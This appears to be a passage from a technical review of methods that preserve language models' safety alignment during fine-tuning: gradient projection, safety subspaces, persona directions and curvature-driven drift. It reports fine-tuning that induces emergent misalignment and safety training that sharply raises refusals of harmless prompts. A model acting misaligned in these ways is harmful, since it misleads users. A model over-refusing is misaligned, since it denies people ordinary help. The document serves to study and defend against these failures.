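On Qwen, OGPSA kept nearly all of the original model's instruction-following ability and was slightly safer than ordinary training, although its MMLU score fell from 73.50 to 70.64. On Llama, OGPSA lost almost 10 points on IFEval, while weight averaging kept more ability but less safety. The table has only one averaging result per model, so a different mix might have come closer to OGPSA. The comparison doesn't include a KL penalty.

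The paper's overall measure of improvement is less reliable than these scores. It averages percentage changes across ten tests, and for Llama it rises from 19.74% with ordinary training to 32.98% with OGPSA. One of the tests is SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The original model scored 1.90% on it, ordinary training lowered this to 0.28%, and OGPSA raised it to 3.28%. These are large percentage changes because the original score was so low, and without SimpleQA ordinary training would have the higher average.

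On SimpleQA, the choice of directions does matter. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.57% with no protection, 1.94% when only the helpfulness direction was protected and 3.17% when only the truthfulness direction was. NSPO's results were less specific, since code worked as well as maths. Another comparison on Qwen tested OGPSA against gradient projection memory, an older method that, like NSPO, protects the leading input directions of each layer. After supervised safety training, the two methods were nearly equal on safety. Gradient projection memory scored 61.92 on IFEval against OGPSA's 63.03, but only 1.06% on SimpleQA against 3.61%.

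The poor LoRA scores conflict with *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which argues that full fine-tuning damages reasoning because it changes the weights in many unnecessary directions, and that limiting the rank of the update avoids most of the interference. If this were generally true, a developer wouldn't need to estimate any capability directions. The OGPSA results may differ because those experiments trained ordinary chat models and included DPO, but LoRA also lowered IFEval scores more than full fine-tuning did after supervised training alone.

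### Removing only the conflict

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², trains on safety and reasoning problems together. It removes only the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the current reasoning gradient. Safety-preserving fine-tuning uses the same rule with the roles reversed.

SAVeR² also favours reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. The constraint then removes less of the safety gradient, but this selection seems to work against the constraint's purpose, because the examples that safety training would harm most drop out of the reasoning gradient.

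In the ablation on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing the projection lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.06% to 90.60% and on LiveCodeBench from 33.73% to 32.53%. The LiveCodeBench scores fit a test of 166 problems, so that difference is two problems. The original model scored 39.76%, about ten problems more than the full method, so the full method still noticeably reduced coding performance. Leaving out the reasoning data lowered the coding score more than removing the projection did, to 30.13%. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell only from 86.63% to 85.29%.

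Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which maths and coding tests can miss. On three sets of harmless prompts that look risky, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% on average. After SAVeR² without training on such prompts, it refused 47.67%, even with the projection protecting its reasoning. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data reduced this to 22.33%. None of NSPO's fourteen tests measures this kind of refusal directly, so part of its gain in safety could also come with more refusals of harmless requests.

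## Testing whether the directions are specific to alignment

Constraining the estimated directions can preserve refusals even when the estimate is poor. The constraint may limit how much the weights change overall, or it may block directions that matter for everything the model does, including refusals. The estimated directions are specific to alignment only if constraining them protects alignment more than constraining a random subspace of equal size does, and harms performance on the new task less than it protects alignment.

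The second test needs a common scale for safety and task accuracy, and the simplest is the share of fine-tuning's effect that the constraint prevents. Suppose fine-tuning raises attack success from 5% to 45% and task accuracy from 50% to 70%. Constraining the estimated directions leaves them at 15% and 66%, which prevents 75% of the damage and loses 20% of the gain. Constraining a random subspace of equal size leaves them at 43% and 69%, which prevents 5% of the damage and loses 5% of the gain. The estimate passes both tests. If accuracy had reached only 55%, the estimate would still beat the random subspace on safety, but it would lose 75% of the gain, so its directions would matter for learning in general.

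### What a random control has to match

"Equal size" usually means equal rank, which makes the first test easy to pass. A random subspace with k of n dimensions contains, on average, k/n of the squared length of any fixed update. Eight random output directions out of 5,120 contain about 0.16% of it, so blocking them changes almost nothing. But fine-tuning updates tend to concentrate in a few directions. If eight estimated directions contain 17% of the update's squared length, blocking them removes about a hundred times as much as blocking eight random ones. That would probably have a larger effect even if the estimated directions had nothing to do with alignment.

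A stricter control constrains a random subspace that blocks as much movement as the alignment-critical directions do. In this example, the subspace would need about 875 dimensions. Another option is to estimate the directions in the same way from harmless training, which shows whether any concentrated subspace would work.

A constraint can also lower the measured misalignment rate by making the model less capable. Domingues and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark for emergent misalignment by scoring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and tracking capability, coherence and refusals. For twelve of their thirteen harmful training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

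### Keeping only the leading directions

Ponkshe et al. ran the broadest test of whether weight differences can be used to estimate safety directions. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. The first k output directions form the columns of U_k and span the candidate safety subspace, whose projector is P_k = U_kU_kᵀ.

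They then fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful examples. This gave a useful update and a harmful one, each of which they could split in two:

- Projecting along the subspace keeps P_kΔ and discards the rest.
- Projecting across it keeps (I − P_k)Δ, which removes the candidate directions from the update.

The test compared the leading directions with two controls of the same rank. One used k singular vectors picked at random from the same weight difference, and the other used the leading singular vectors of a random matrix.

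The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in the subspace:

E_k(Δ) = ‖P_kΔ‖²/‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This ratio rose in proportion to k, and it was about the same for useful and harmful updates and for all three kinds of subspace. A quarter of the directions therefore held roughly a quarter of either update. Harmful training evidently doesn't move the weights especially far along the leading directions of alignment, or especially far across them. It also means that the random controls matched the leading directions in both rank and amount of movement.

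The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows maths accuracy after the useful update and harmfulness (on the 1-to-5 scale) after the harmful one. The "leading" and "random" results come from keeping only a quarter of the directions, with the random ones taken from a random matrix.

| Model | Maths (%), before → after | Leading | Random | Harmfulness, before → after | Leading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
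| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The leading directions carried more of the harm than random ones in all five models, and more of the maths gain in four. Ponkshe et al. conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether it teaches something useful or harmful.

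The leading quarter of directions, however, kept nearly three times as much of the increase in harmfulness as a random quarter did, but only about one and a half times as much of the gain in maths. Averaged over the five models, the leading quarter kept 37% of the harmfulness increase and 29% of the maths gain, while the random quarter kept 13% and 20%. This suggests some specificity, although the maths figures are rounded to whole points and some of the gains are small. Harmfulness scores may also change less evenly with the size of an update than accuracy does.

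These results cast doubt on the assumption in Safe LoRA and AsFT that movement along the weight difference is safe. Keeping only the part of a harmful update that lies in the leading directions would leave the model more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size.

### Removing the leading directions

Removing the harm from a mixed update would be more useful to developers. Ponkshe et al. fine-tuned the same models on maths data with 20% harmful examples, then projected the candidate directions out of the update. Both maths accuracy and harmfulness fell as they removed more directions. Compared with removing random directions, removing the leading ones reduced maths accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. The estimate therefore fails both tests, and the hint of specificity in the separate updates doesn't appear in the mixed one.

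The size of these effects is uncertain because the table of results for the mixed data has the wrong caption or the wrong numbers. The caption describes keeping the directions, and the scores rise with the share of directions, as they would if the directions were kept. In Llama-2-7B, all three subspaces have the same 23% accuracy and harmfulness score of 1.91 at a quarter of the directions.

Ponkshe et al. checked several other explanations. General knowledge stayed within about a point at every projection setting in the two models they checked, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed below about 6%, so the changes in harmfulness don't just reflect a broken or over-cautious model. They also projected ten layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found none where safety changed separately from maths performance. A version of Llama-3.2-1B that they trained for safety with direct preference optimisation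 showed the same pattern.

To separate safety from the rest of post-training, they also built a subspace from the weight difference produced by fine-tuning the base models only on safe answers. The results were similar, but this is a weak test because the fine-tuning hardly made the models safe, so the weight difference may capture little about safety. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model.

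### Overlap between updates

The leading directions of the weight difference might be the wrong place to look. To test for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe et al. measured how much different updates have in common. For each update, they kept just enough of the leading output directions to account for a fraction η of its squared size. If Q_V and Q_W hold the directions for two updates, with k_V and k_W columns, the mode subspace overlap is

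MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d, where k_V and k_W are the numbers of directions in each subspace and d is the number of output dimensions. For random subspaces of 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 0.05.

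If alignment had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should share it, since they change safety in opposite ways. All pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, except with the safety-tuned models, where the useful and safety updates were closest.

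This measure has two weaknesses as a test of separability. The useful and harmful updates start from the same model and use the same training recipe, so they could share directions unrelated to content. The measure also ignores which inputs trigger a change. Suppose two updates are uvᵀ and uwᵀ, where v and w are perpendicular input directions. Both write to the output direction u, so their overlap is 1. But the first responds only to inputs along v and the second only to inputs along w, and the two are perpendicular as changes to the weight matrix. A constraint on the layer's inputs could block one without affecting the other. The projections across and along the subspace have the same limitation because they act only on outputs.

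Ponkshe et al. also compared activations on 5,000 maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. All three sets overlapped more than expected by chance, and the two harmful sets were not consistently closer to each other than to maths. Classifiers can still recognise harmful requests almost perfectly, because they need only one direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ, even if it accounts for a tiny share of the activations' size, whereas the largest directions dominate this overlap measure. Ponkshe et al. accept that one can find directions in a given model that strongly control refusal. They dispute that such directions form a stable subspace for safety alone, an assumption they attribute to Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, among others.

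### Whether different data give the same region

A region specific to alignment should also not depend much on the examples used to find it. Li and colleagues make this a third requirement, alongside an effect on safety and no effect on other abilities. Besides the weight scores described earlier, they tested a method that selects whole neurons. The regions it found across ten safety datasets overlapped by 0.48 to 0.62, but by only 0.14 to 0.19 once they excluded neurons that ordinary tasks use.

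This measure is strict because it divides the number of neurons common to all ten regions by the number that appear in any of them. If all ten regions shared exactly half their neurons and had nothing else in common, the overlap would be 0.5/5.5, or 0.09. The regions could therefore share a substantial core despite the low figures. But the region's edges clearly depend on the data. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a tenth dataset lowered the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source.

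### Removing a persona from activations and from gradients

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a different kind of estimate, taken from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the text was identical, the differences in activations reflected how the prompt described the writer. The leading directions of these differences formed a persona subspace with up to four dimensions at each of three layers.

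Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made 27.7% of its replies to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. The persona subspace was not removed during testing, so the lower rate came from the weights that training produced. Adding the main persona direction to the original model's activations raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%, whereas adding a random vector of the same length caused none.

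That is a clear pass on the first test, though Nadaf matched the random subspace only in rank and not in how much of the activations it carried. The second test is harder to judge. The model also stopped learning the reckless advice it was trained on, with adherence falling from 90.2% to zero. A developer may not mind that loss, but it leaves open whether the projection removed misalignment or the ability to play any bad character. The adherence measure can't show which, because it uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that raises those scores automatically lowers adherence.

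Constraining the same subspace directly in the weights did not protect against misalignment. Nadaf trained LoRA modules only on the matrices that write to the model's main activation stream, and removed the persona directions from the gradient at every step. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and adherence to the trained behaviour was also similar, at 81.9% and 80.1%.

This is probably because fine-tuning barely uses these directions. In the published misaligned models that Nadaf examined, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, no more than a random component of the same size would. Blocking it therefore leaves nearly the whole update in place. Yet when Nadaf allowed gradients only along the persona directions, misalignment still reached 11.5%, with adherence at 50.7%. Training can apparently produce misalignment through these directions when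 no others are available, but it ordinarily uses others. A direction that controls behaviour in the activations may therefore be the wrong one to protect in the weights.

### Blocking the directions that training uses

To get a better estimate in weight space, Nadaf used the weight updates from three published versions of the model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf calls the eight leading output directions shared by these updates a write core. In a new fine-tuning run, Nadaf removed these directions from the gradients of all 96 trained matrices.

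With the Adam optimiser, updates can enter the core even when the gradient is projected out of it, so Nadaf checked the final weights and found negligible leakage in this case. The core accounted for 17.1% of the trained output factors' squared size without the constraint and 0.08% with it, below the 0.16% expected by chance.

The main outcome was a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over 195 questions unrelated to the training data. Lower is better. A second margin measured how readily the model portrayed a capable bad character when asked, for example by writing a villain's dialogue, instead of refusing.

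| Constraint | Misalignment margin | Bad-character margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Write core blocked | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Random core blocked | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Blocking the core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random core of the same rank. The evidence that the core has any effect is weak. Counting each question separately gives p = 0.033 in a one-sided test, but grouping questions that share a prompt, which is Nadaf's own standard, gives p = 0.052. The experiment also used only one model, one training seed, one constraint strength and one random core.

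The effect is also small. Before any fine-tuning, the model's average margin on a set of 195 questions was −79.44. If the two sets are the same, fine-tuning raised the margin by about 45 and the constraint reversed about 1% of that increase. The share of replies that a judge rated as misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and Nadaf didn't have the random arm judged.

The random core is also a lenient control because, although it has the same rank as the write core, it would normally hold only about a hundredth as much of the update. Fine-tuning of any kind may change the weights mostly along the write core. Nadaf found that small movements along the write core changed the model's predictions on ordinary text about seven times as much as movements along a random core, which fits Ponkshe et al.'s picture of generally sensitive directions. A core built from harmless fine-tuning would be a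 better comparison, but Nadaf did not make one.

On the second test, the estimate failed by a rule Nadaf had set in advance, that the misalignment margin had to fall by more than the margin for portraying a bad character. The margin for portraying a bad character fell by 5.81, over ten times as much as the misalignment margin. Only the write core caused this loss, so its directions are somehow related to bad characters. But both margins are higher when text by a bad author is more likely, so a constraint that made all such text less likely would lower both. Running the constraint at a lower strength could show whether it can reduce misalignment while preserving the model's ability to write a villain.

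### Replies to the negative results

One reply is that these experiments do not show that no safety region exists. Ponkshe et al. titled the first version of their study, from 2025, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they narrowed this to "not linearly distinct" and left non-linear structure for future work. A linear projector would miss, for example, a safety mechanism in which the effect of one weight change depends on another.

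There is only indirect evidence that the directions are specific to alignment. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) compressed the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat so that safe and unsafe content were no longer linearly separable, and suggests that the model may then encode safety non-linearly. One version of the method left the structure of truthfulness and emotion intact, so safety was at least partly separable from those two concepts. These results concern activations and don't identify which weights to protect.

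A second reply is that safety may look entangled only because researchers describe the model in the wrong coordinates. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found that safety training shifted Llama-3-8B's activations along several directions. One mainly controlled refusal, and smaller ones represented features such as role-play. An estimator that expects a single direction would miss most of this structure. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues for using the features of a sparse autoencoder. It proves that these features can recover a safety subspace U with arbitrarily small error, measured as ‖P_U − P_Û‖ for an estimate Û, while some error always remains in the ordinary representation. But the proof assumes that a fixed set of safety-relevant features exists, which is close to what Ponkshe et al. dispute.

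Researchers have tested the argument about coordinates, but without a matched control. Kim and colleagues froze 10% of the entries in WSR-Tune's rotated weights and got a lower attack success rate (14.67%) than when they froze half of the ordinary weights (18.43%). The rotated basis evidently helps, but this result doesn't show that the frozen entries are specific to safety. The claim behind LSSF that a low-rank part of a weight difference isolates safety also lacks a random control.

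The most promising reply is that a weight difference shows where training moved the model, while a functional estimate measures which changes would affect refusals. Ponkshe et al. didn't test subspaces from gradients, Fisher information or a layer's inputs. Better functional estimates do seem to help. *ASCENT* (2026) reports that a refined estimate of the safety gradient improved both safety and task performance over the estimator it replaced in all 16 combinations of model and task.

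Among functional methods, GuardSpace comes closest to passing the second test. In the maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues, its projector prevented most of the unsafe replies, and accuracy was 28.0% with it and 28.6% without. If safety and maths were inseparable, one would expect preventing that many unsafe replies to lower accuracy more. Whether GuardSpace passes the first test is still unknown, because Zhang and colleagues' random control was unsound. SafeAnchor's directions also still need to be compared with a random subspace that blocks as much movement.

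Most functional estimates are not designed to be specific in the first place. *When Safety Routing Breaks*, for instance, computes its Fisher matrix only on harmful prompts with refusals, so it would rank a direction highly even if every other task depended on it too. A developer could instead look for directions u that make the ratio

uᵀF_harm u / uᵀF_task u

as large as possible, where F_harm and F_task are the Fisher matrices on harmful prompts and on the new task. Suppose three weights have sensitivities of 100, 90 and 1 on harmful prompts, and 100, 1 and 100 on the task. The usual estimate would protect the first weight before the second, but the ratio favours the second, which matters almost as much for refusals and hardly at all for the task. The danger is that the ratio would be less reliable than either matrix alone. Li and colleagues found just this kind of instability when they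 excluded the parts of their regions that ordinary tasks use.

Nadaf suggests, but has not yet built, another functional estimate that could explain why the persona subspace worked in activations but not in weights. The experiment used the activation directions themselves as directions for the weights to avoid. Instead, one could measure how strongly an activation h points along a persona direction u, as r = uᵀh, and compute the gradient of r with respect to all the weights. This gives the weight changes that would move the activation most along u, and requires one backward pass per prompt.

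## Keeping the constraint valid while the weights move

An estimate of the sensitive directions describes the reference model, but training moves the weights away from that model. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues argued that this undermines most defences. They say training can start at right angles to the sensitive subspace and still curve into it.

### The argument for curved drift

The argument treats training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where the weights follow dθ/dt = −g(θ). Here g is the gradient of the task loss, and t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. F is the Fisher matrix on aligned answers at the reference model, and P projects onto its d leading eigenvectors. The result needs three conditions:

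1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient has almost no component in the subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss.

The vector (∇g)g measures how the gradient turns as the weights move. The derivation takes four steps:

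1. Differentiate dθ/dt = −g again. The acceleration of the weights is −(∇g)(dθ/dt), which equals (∇g)g.
2. The update after a short time is therefore Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²(∇g)g.
3. Project this onto the sensitive subspace. The first term nearly vanishes by condition 2. By condition 3, the second has a length of at least ½γt² when weighted by sensitivity.
4. The damage to alignment is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, or half the square of that length, which gives γ²t⁴/8.

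Displacement inside the subspace thus grows as t² and damage as t⁴. If the first gradient overlapped with the subspace, displacement would grow as t and damage as t², so the damage would start sooner.

Suppose the task loss is −y + 0.5xy, the alignment cost is 50x², and both weights start at 0. The initial gradient is (0, −1), so training changes only y at first. Once y is positive, lowering x reduces the task loss, so training starts to decrease x. After training time t, to leading order, y ≈ t and x ≈ −t²/4, so the alignment cost is 3.125t⁴. The exact solution, x = 2 − 2cosh(t/2), stays close to −t²/4 for a while.

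| Time t | x | Alignment cost | 3.125t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | −0.063 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| 1 | −0.255 | 3.26 | 3.13 |
| 2 | −1.086 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

Doubling the time roughly doubles the progress on y but multiplies the damage by about 16, so a developer who watched only the first few steps would see almost no damage.

### Gaps in the proof

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't quite establish the t⁴ law, although they call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under these conditions. It shows that the damage is at least a t⁴ term minus a remainder of order t³, and t³ is larger than t⁴ at short times. If the remainder in the example were t³, the lower bound would be 3.125t⁴ − t³, which is negative until t reaches 0.32. The example has no such remainder because its alignment loss function is exactly quadratic.

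They also didn't measure γ in any real model, because they think second derivatives take too much computation. However, condition 3 requires only the vector (∇g)g, not the whole matrix. A developer can approximate this vector by computing the gradients at θ₀ and at θ₀ + sg for a small s, then dividing their difference by s. The developer could then estimate γ before training by projecting the result onto the leading eigenvectors of F.

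They also did not plot damage against training time. The nearest available data come from Guo and colleagues. With plain LoRA, the safety score fell by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points over their three tasks. Under a t⁴ law, the second fall would be 15 times the first. The theorem covers only the start of training and concerns log-probabilities instead of a bounded score, so these results don't refute it. But they suggest that the law is of little use for predicting damage over runs of ordinary length.

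### What a fixed projection prevents

The theorem describes unconstrained training. If a developer projects every update, the weights follow dθ/dt = −(I − P)g(θ), and PΔ stays at zero however sharply the gradient turns. In the example, x stays at 0 while y grows, and alignment does not degrade. This requires projecting the final update, not just the gradient, because Adam can turn a projected gradient into an update with a component in the subspace.

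Springer and colleagues write that projection gives only temporary protection unless it tracks the changing subspace, because curvature bends the training path back into it. This is a fair criticism of checking only the first gradient and then training freely. Projecting every update also removes the motion that curvature causes, so this drift cannot occur inside the fixed subspace.

Changes outside the protected directions can still cause damage. If the original estimate was wrong, the projection protects the wrong directions. Small sensitivities can also add up. Moving 0.1 along one direction with a sensitivity of 100 causes 0.5 units of damage, and so does moving 0.1 along each of 10,000 directions with a sensitivity of 0.01. Condition 1 assumes that small sensitivities don't add up this way, but a method that protects 90% of the Fisher total leaves the other 10% unprotected.

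The sensitive directions can also rotate. Suppose refusals depend on x + y²/4, and the alignment cost is 50(x + y²/4)². At the start, only x matters. By the time y reaches 1, the sensitive direction is (1, 0.5), about 27° away. A projection that holds x at 0 keeps PΔ at zero, but the cost is still 3.125y⁴. If y grows steadily, this is the same t⁴ growth as before.

Re-estimating the direction greatly reduces the final loss in this example. If the developer divides the interval from y = 0 to y = 1 into N equal parts and estimates the direction at the start of each, the final loss is 3.125/N².

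| Number of estimates | Final alignment cost |
|---|---|
| 1 (never updated) | 3.125 |
| 2 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.031 |

But re-estimating the directions doesn't undo earlier damage. The new projector also blocks the movement that would restore the refusals, so the model stays at its current level of safety. Recovering the lost refusals requires a separate repair step.

### What the appendix on rotation proves

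Springer and colleagues address rotation in an appendix. They assume that F changes at a limited rate, so that ‖F(θ) − F(θ₀)‖ ≤ L‖Δ‖ for some constant L. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about eigenvectors, then gives

‖P(θ) − P(θ₀)‖ ≤ 2L‖Δ‖/Λ

where Λ is the gap between the smallest protected eigenvalue and the largest unprotected one. This is an upper limit on rotation, so it doesn't show that the subspace rotates in any real model.

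The appendix uses the limit to check whether the t⁴ law still holds under rotation in unconstrained training. Rotation subtracts up to ρt² from the drift, for some constant ρ, leaving at least (γ/2 − ρ)t². The law therefore needs γ > 2ρ, although the paper gives the condition as γ > ρ. The main text describes rotation as affecting constant factors and lower-order terms, but ρt² is of the same order as the drift and could cancel it.

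The same limit is mildly reassuring for a developer who uses a fixed projector. If P(θ₀)Δ = 0, the part of the update inside the rotated subspace has length at most 2L‖Δ‖²/Λ. With L = 5, Λ = 10 and an update of length 0.1, this maximum is 0.01, a tenth of the update's length. The limit is useless when Λ is very small, because two directions with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap places after a very small change in the weights. Springer and colleagues did not estimate L or Λ for a language model.

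### Testing the geometry on real models

Springer and colleagues tested whether F is low-rank and whether overlap with its leading directions predicts damage. To measure the spectrum of F, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A few eigenvalues dominated in every type of weight matrix.

Some concentration was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares refusals with ordinary science questions. Averaged over the model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total of the top 64 on refusals and 27% on science questions. The top five made up 66% on refusals and 52% on science questions. Sensitivity is more concentrated on refusals, but about a third of what was measured there still lies outside the top five directions.

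Springer and colleagues used an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, to predict damage. The score is twice the usual quadratic estimate of the damage, and they computed it after compressing the update and the gradients with the same random projection. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
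|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths, 100 problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

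In full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the first three datasets from the last three. It failed on the selected Alpaca examples, which other researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples matter most for the theory because they look harmless but badly damaged both models under full fine-tuning. The score was also low for maths, although 100 maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

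For LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that curvature matters more when the update has low rank, but they tested neither explanation. The failure matters because most selective methods train with LoRA. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below the original 1.11, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

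The score requires Δ, so a developer can compute it only after training, although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk before deployment from the training data and F alone. The score also tests only the static quadratic estimate and does not show whether curvature caused the overlap. Springer and colleagues tested no projection defence, so their claim that such defences fail rests on the theory.

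### How much the sensitive directions change

Guo and colleagues provide the best measurements of rotation. The protected directions at the start and end of SafeAnchor's three tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, or an angle of about 35°, compared with an expected 0.006 for random subspaces of the same size. They seem to have compared merged directions, which already include the old ones, so the newly estimated directions may have rotated further.

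A 35° error did far less harm here than it would in the earlier two-weight example. With the KL penalty and repair steps in place, keeping the original directions over three tasks still gave 88% of SafeAnchor's safety improvement over plain LoRA, though updating them was worthwhile.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* instead measured how much the sensitivity changed in size. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in the final layer's last feed-forward matrix rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The safety eigenvalues fell in the middle layers.

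Where sensitivity has risen, a Fisher penalty with fixed coefficients becomes too weak, but a projector remains valid as long as the sensitive directions haven't changed. The paper doesn't report whether they rotated.

Weaker refusals may also explain part of the rise. In the earlier one-weight model, the estimate from fixed refusals rises about 11-fold if the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.967, without any change in the underlying mechanism. Weaker refusals can't explain why the middle layers moved the other way, so the final layers probably play some special role.

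### How often to re-estimate

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* gives the most direct test of different schedules, though its method, OGPSA, has the reverse aim of protecting ability during safety training. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B after preference training. StrongReject measures safety, and the other three tests measure ability. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Directions updated | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
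|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Never | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |

Directions that were never updated protected nothing on SimpleQA but gave the best score of all on MMLU. Frequent updates also raised safety by up to 17 points. Because the constraint is supposed to remove part of the safety gradient, something besides better protection of ability must be happening. The paper recommends updating the directions every 5 steps for preference training and every 30 for supervised training. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

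Methods based on a layer's inputs seem to need fewer updates, or none. Kim and colleagues computed WSR-Tune's rotated coordinates once and kept them fixed, and attack success stayed low. GuardSpace's fixed projector also remained effective over ten passes through the data.

An input-based projector should stay valid for longer as the weights change. Each gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, and training can change the output sensitivities δ because they depend on the weights of later layers. But if every trained layer has an exact projector that blocks all the sampled inputs x, those inputs never change on the sampled prompts. Every later gradient on those prompts therefore stays in the blocked space, even if δ changes. A method that protects only a few gradient directions relies on fixed values of δ as well as x, so it can go out of date much faster.

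This advantage weakens when the projector is approximate or covers only some of the trained matrices, as Peng and colleagues' fixed projector does. Updating the estimate also doesn't help with inputs that the sampled prompts never activate.

Hossain and colleagues kept the protected activation directions fixed in their guard models, but updated the weight on each direction every 50 steps and the overall penalty strength every 20. These updates had little chance to affect the results because the runs lasted only about 190 steps. The direction weights changed about three times. Smoothing limited each change in penalty strength to 2.5%, so nine updates could raise it by only about a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.125.

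### Flatter training as an alternative

A developer could try to keep training in regions with little curvature instead of tracking the sensitive directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) for this. At each step, ASAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the task loss, then updates the model using the gradient at the changed weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low over a wide area. The table shows attack success in models that were first trained on about 10,000 refusals and, before fine-tuning, answered none of the harmful requests in the test.

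| Model and number of Alpaca examples | Full fine-tuning (%) | ASAM (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

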